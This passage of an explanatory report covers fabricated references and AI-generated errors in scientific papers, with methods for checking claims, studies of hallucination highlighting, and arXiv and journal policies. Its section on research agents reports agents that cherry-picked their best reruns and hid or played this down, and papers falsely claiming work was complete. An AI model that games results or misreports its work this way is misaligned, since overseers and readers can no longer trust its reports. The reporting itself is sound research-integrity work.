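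Researchers disagree about when a fabricated reference should lead to retraction. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, former editors of two medical journals, argued in a commentary on Topaz's audit that papers with fabricated references should always be retracted, because authors are responsible for everything in a paper. Topaz and David Resnik, a research-integrity specialist at the US National Institutes of Health, would retract a paper only if the fabricated references matter to its conclusions. For one or two incidental references, Topaz prefers a correction. Retracting every affected paper would deter carelessness, but it would also remove sound results over a mistake in the background section.

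Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026) reports that publishers had not corrected, retracted or otherwise acted on 98.4% of the affected papers at the time of the audit. Even a well-publicised case can remain uncorrected. A November 2025 paper in a Springer Nature journal cited a nonexistent *Nature* article by a cofounder of Retraction Watch, a site that tracks retractions. Retraction Watch's *A year later, Springer Nature journal hasn’t updated article with fake reference* (2026) found the reference still in place a year later.

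## Using detection in scientific writing

Publishers rarely correct a fabricated reference once a paper is out, so the best time to catch one is before submission. The same is true of other errors, but they need different checks. Suppose a scientist has tested an exercise programme on people with high blood pressure, and a chatbot drafts this paragraph:

> Hansen and Lee showed in 2021 that supervised exercise lowers blood pressure in older adults. A later trial found a mean reduction of 6.2 mmHg after twelve weeks. Most studies have found that supervised programmes work better than home-based ones. In our 84 patients, blood pressure fell by 7.9 mmHg.

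The names and numbers here are invented. The times in the table are rough estimates:

| Sentence | Most useful check | Time | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reference | Search for the title, then open the article | A few minutes | A real article that does not support the claim, unless the author reads it |
| The number from a trial | Find it in the article, with its conditions | About five minutes | Mistakes in the article itself |
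| The summary of the field | Search the literature again, including for contrary results | Hours or days | Studies that the search does not find |
| The author's own result | Compare it with the output of the right analysis | Minutes, if the files are in order | Errors in the measurements or the analysis |

### Checking the four sentences

Searching a database is a more reliable way to check a reference than any confidence signal. If the search finds nothing, asking the chatbot several times who wrote the article may expose a fabrication, but even if the answers agree, the writer still needs to find the article. The search should come after the last AI edit, because a chatbot can add a reference while polishing the text, as Topaz discovered.

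Repeated sampling may expose the 6.2 mmHg figure if the chatbot made it up from memory. Sampling is less likely to help if the chatbot misread a supplied article, since the chatbot may misread it the same way each time. Asking a model to check the number against the article is also risky. *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review* (2025) describes a test in which researchers planted errors in a table of data from ten sources and had a model review it. The model approved nine of the ten wrong publication dates. It also missed all 40 cells whose contents the researchers had swapped between columns or rows, and it gave page numbers to support these wrong entries.

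Newer models may do better, but an author doesn't have to rely on their judgments. The author can ask the model for the exact sentence or table row that contains the number, then search the article for those words. The search will find no match if the model invented the quotation. The author still has to read the text around the number, because 6.2 mmHg might be the result for a subgroup or for a different measure of blood pressure.

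The third sentence contains no name, date or number, so a probe trained on entities has nothing to flag. A fact-checking program could look for supporting papers for about a dollar per claim, going by DeepFact-Eval's figures. However, the sentence may be false because of papers that the draft leaves out. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that model judges can verify what an AI-written clinical note contains but tend to miss what it omits. The author can search for trials in which home programmes did just as well. Replacing "most studies agree" with a count, such as "four of the six trials we found", gives readers something they can check.

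No outside source can confirm the 7.9 mmHg, so the author has to compare it with the study's own records. Finding the same number somewhere in those records is not enough. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) labelled 256 numerical claims from papers that AI agents had written about their own experiments. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agents' files but came from the wrong experiment, metric or run. A program that only searched the files for each number would have accepted 87% to 95% of these misattributed numbers.

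The team's own checker tests whether the words around a number point to a particular result, and compares that result with nearby decoys. It certified 85 claims, and human annotators could trace 78 of them to the right source, a precision of 92%. But it certified only 23% of all claims, and the annotators could also trace most of the uncertified ones. Authors should therefore check uncertified numbers by hand. A language model given the same evidence recovered more of the traceable claims but accepted about three times as many misattributed numbers.

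An author who controls the analysis can have the analysis script insert its results into the manuscript. This prevents copying errors and lets anyone trace each number to the analysis that produced it. The script might still use the wrong data, for instance by leaving out patients who dropped out.

### Getting access to probes

None of these checks requires hidden states. A probe, which does require them, could still help by showing an author which claims to check first, but most users of hosted models can't run one. Hosted models run on a provider's servers, and the provider returns text without the hidden states. The newest models often don't return token probabilities either. Providers also have a commercial reason to keep hidden states private, since the states could help a competitor imitate the model.

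A provider could run a probe on its own servers and return a score for each token or claim without releasing the hidden states. A linear probe needs only one weighted sum per token, which is negligible compared with the computation needed to generate the token. The scores would also take up much less space than the hidden states. In Llama-3.3-70B, a hidden state contains 8,192 numbers. At two bytes per number, the states from a single layer for a 1,000-token answer take up about 16 megabytes, while one score per token would take up about 2 kilobytes.

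For authors to know how much to trust such scores, the provider would have to publish the probe's precision and recall for each kind of claim. It would also have to retest the probe whenever the model changed, because a probe trained on one version may not work on the next. Providers may also hesitate to draw attention to their models' mistakes. *Catch Me if You Search* (2025) found that showing people web search results helped them detect hallucinations but lowered their opinion of the system, and calls this a dilemma for developers.

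A laboratory can probe an open-weight model as it reads text from a hosted model. An 8-billion-parameter model needs about 16 gigabytes of graphics memory at two bytes per parameter. Running it locally also keeps an unpublished draft off other companies' servers. Some research teams have released trained probes, including the one in *SpanUQ* (2026), which scores the uncertainty of individual passages. These probes are largely untested on text from current closed models. If the open model writes well enough, a laboratory could instead draft with it and probe it directly.

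### Whether highlighting helps people find errors

Kamei, Sakata and colleagues (2026), in *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization*, asked 12 people to answer multiple-choice questions about fictional company documents. For each task, participants saw an AI-written answer containing up to two planted errors, and they could open the source documents. Everyone used four displays:

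| Display | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| No highlighting | 78.1% |
| Suspect sentences in one colour | 84.4% |
| Separate colours for contradicted and unsupported sentences | 87.5% |
| Separate colours with explanations | 86.9% |

Highlighting clearly helped, but the differences between the three highlighted displays were too small to be conclusive. Participants still tended to rank the displays with more information as more useful. They opened the sources about 9 times per 20 tasks with explanations, compared with 12 times with only the two colours. The evidence for this difference is weak, but several participants said that the explanations saved them effort.

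The detector in this experiment was much better than most. According to the published counts, it highlighted all 104 sentences labelled as errors and only 19 of the 501 correct ones. Participants could therefore trust the unhighlighted text without accepting any of the labelled errors. Obeso and colleagues' best probe missed more than a quarter of hallucinated entities, so a reader who trusted everything it left unflagged would accept many errors.

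Kamei and colleagues also reversed the detector's labels on half of a further set of tasks. People answered 78.6% of questions correctly with the reversed labels and 90.0% with the normal ones. Wrong labels may therefore eliminate the benefit of highlighting, but the two groups of tasks contained different questions, which could also explain the gap.

*SpanUQ* warns that readers may assume someone has checked the unhighlighted text. This assumption is most dangerous for errors that a model repeats consistently. Confidence labels can also mislead. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users. One took high confidence to mean that the chatbot had already verified its answer. Others thought a confidence percentage meant the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source.

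The same team showed 5,151 people chatbot answers about gardening, mathematics and medicine, with various labels for confidence or sources. The labels slightly changed people's opinions of the chatbot, but this effect disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. The experiment measured perceptions such as trust, so it provides little evidence of how many errors people would catch. Warren and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which highlighting uncertain passages reduced over-reliance on AI but led people to reject more correct answers.

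Highlighting can also make a wrong answer more convincing if it marks support instead of doubt. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) had models highlight the facts in their answers that came from the question. People took an average of 47 seconds to check an answer, down from 62, and became better at recognising right answers. But when an answer was wrong, the highlights tended to make people believe it was right. Links to sources in a chatbot's answer might have the same effect on an author who does not open them.

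A ranked list of things to check may work better than scattered warnings. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that groups doubtful passages, ranks them by priority and suggests what to do about each. In a study of 18 people with limited capacity for checking, the tool made verification more efficient than plain confidence cues did.

These studies are mostly small, and none tested scientists checking their own drafts. They support using a detector to decide what to check first, but not to skip unflagged references or numbers, each of which takes only minutes to check.

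### Papers written by research agents

An author who ran the experiments can often tell when a sentence misdescribes them. This safeguard disappears when an AI agent designs the experiments, runs them and writes the paper.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a training method for language models. Epoch AI then compared the results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen. Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement after an adjustment for slower training, and Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

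Both write-ups suggested more success than this. The agents had repeated nearly identical training runs and reported the best scores. Fable 5 described the reruns in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its paper, and Sol did not mention them at all in its own. Both papers also barely acknowledged the earlier work the agents had based their methods on.

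Choosing the best run can make a useless method look effective. If scores vary randomly between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will score about 1.5 points above the average. That score is real and comes from the right experiment, so it could pass a check against the logs. To find the problem, a reader needs to know how many runs the agent made and how it chose which to report.

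In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found a different kind of overstatement. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished conference papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each question. The agents completed the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but the researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the results and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

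Kirgis and colleagues found no evidence that the agents had hidden or misrepresented data, and the agents dropped attractive claims when later experiments went against them. Their mistake was to draw broad negative conclusions from small experiments. One agent tried a few ways of detecting a change in a model's data and concluded that no useful signal existed inside the model. The reviewer called this conclusion "a huge leap". The main conclusion of such a paper could be unsupported even if every number in it were correct.

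The difference in tasks may explain why only Epoch's agents inflated their numbers. Epoch asked for a higher score on fixed metrics, so a lucky rerun improved the apparent result. Kirgis and colleagues asked for a paper that reviewers would accept, and their agents responded to criticism by adding caveats. Both studies were small, and they also used different models. The reviewers in Kirgis and colleagues' study knew that AI had written the papers.

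A larger benchmark, *Into the Unknown* (2026), had nine agents attempt 15 open research problems. None of the 135 submissions met all its requirements. In 90, the paper did not match the code. In 85, reported numbers contradicted the evidence, and 68 falsely claimed that some work was complete. These counts come from a language-model judge, and the choice of judge affects the results. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues regraded 30 of the submissions with a different judge, twice as many passed the integrity checks.

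Of the 135 submissions, 128 also lacked adequate records, such as a plan dated before the experiments or training logs for every run. A scientist who delegates experiments to an agent should insist on these records and read them before the paper. Reviewers of such papers should ask for them too.

AI reviewers can help authors and human reviewers find weaknesses, but they prioritise them poorly. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, the AI reviewers raised many of the human reviewers' main objections but listed them among numerous minor ones. They also rejected nearly every draft. Because both final papers were bad, the study cannot show whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good one.

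### Rules and penalties

arXiv now has some of the strictest rules on unchecked AI output. In May 2026, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced a one-year ban for authors whose submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check a language model's output. His examples, quoted by 404 Media, include hallucinated references and leftover instructions from a chatbot to fill in a table with real numbers. After the ban, arXiv will accept the authors' papers only if a reputable peer-reviewed venue has accepted them first.

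Authors may still use AI tools under arXiv's ban, which The Next Web calls the first formal penalty of its kind from a major preprint platform. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports that research-integrity experts welcomed the ban but warned that it may be impossible to enforce at scale. Their doubts seem justified, because arXiv did not systematically check reference lists when Zhao and colleagues studied its moderation.

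The number of papers makes enforcement harder. Writing for arXiv in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) reports that it received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier. On 1 October, arXiv introduced a stopgap limit. Each submitter may send two papers per calendar month and have three under consideration at once, and rejected papers count toward the limit, according to Avasthi (2026). She objects that this ties the pace of science to the time volunteer moderators can spare. Submissions still rose to 42,000 in the limit's first month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

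Journals' rules on AI have focused on disclosure and responsibility. Since 2023, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors has recommended that journals require authors to disclose their use of AI when they submit a paper. It says that chatbots cannot be authors and that people are responsible for the accuracy of the text and its citations. Springer Nature also does not accept language models as authors, and it asks researchers to document any use of them other than copy-editing. Violations can lead to rejection or, after publication, to correction or retraction.

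ICLR, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, announced in August 2025 that authors submitting to its 2026 conference had to disclose their use of language models. It warned that it could reject papers without review for undisclosed use or for serious falsehoods produced by a model. But authors can disclose AI use without checking their references, and reviewers may not check them either. Kirgis and colleagues note that NeurIPS, another large conference, asks reviewers to examine a paper's core arguments but not to verify every line.

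Reviewers who use AI must also protect the authors' confidentiality. The medical editors' committee tells them not to upload a manuscript to a service that cannot guarantee confidentiality. A checker that runs on the reviewer's own computer avoids that problem, though the reviewer may still need the journal's permission.

### Automated screening

Journals and archives could require that software look up every reference in a submission. The strongest argument for this is Zhao and colleagues' finding that present checks miss most fabrications. A lookup checks whether a work exists, so no one has to guess whether AI wrote the text. It also costs little, and authors can correct mistakes found before publication without a formal notice or retraction.

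The main argument against it is the number of false alarms. Zhao and colleagues checked about 44 references per paper, so a month of 40,363 submissions to arXiv would contain roughly 1.8 million. After two rounds of database searches, 1.54% of their references still had no match. At that rate, arXiv would get about 27,000 alerts a month. They estimated that 0.39% of arXiv references are fabricated, which would be only about 7,000 a month, so about three-quarters of the alerts would be false even if the search caught every fabrication.

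If the false alarms were random, about 40% of papers with 44 genuine references would get at least one. In practice, authors who cite old books, theses, local reports or articles in languages that the databases cover poorly would get more false alarms than authors who cite recent articles in well-known English-language journals. They would therefore have to prove more often that their sources exist.

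Further searches remove many of these false alarms, but even after several filters, about one in eleven of the references that Topaz and colleagues classed as fabricated may be real. That error rate is low enough to justify asking an author to check a reference, but not to justify a one-year ban.

Screening could also encourage a form of misconduct that is harder for readers to spot. An author who gets an alert could replace the fabricated reference with any real paper on the same topic. The new reference would pass the screening even if the paper does not support the claim.

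Software that judges the claims themselves is even less suitable for imposing penalties. AI review systems did poorly when *Beyond Imitation* (2026) tested them on papers with planted contradictions. People judged that 34% of a sample of 50 contradictions did not fit coherently with the surrounding sentences, which should have made those easier to find. Human and automated reviewers can also disagree widely about how many errors there are. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* cites a study of AI-written clinical notes in which clinicians found errors in 6.2% and an automated reviewer found them in 24.4%.

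The case for mandatory screening of references is therefore strong, as long as an alert leads to a question rather than a penalty. The software could privately send the author a list of unmatched references, and the author could reply with a link, a library record or a scan of the title page. An editor would look only at the references that remained unexplained. If the author had replaced a reference, the editor could also ask for the passage that supports the claim. arXiv already requires incontrovertible evidence before it imposes its ban, and a failed database search does not meet that standard.
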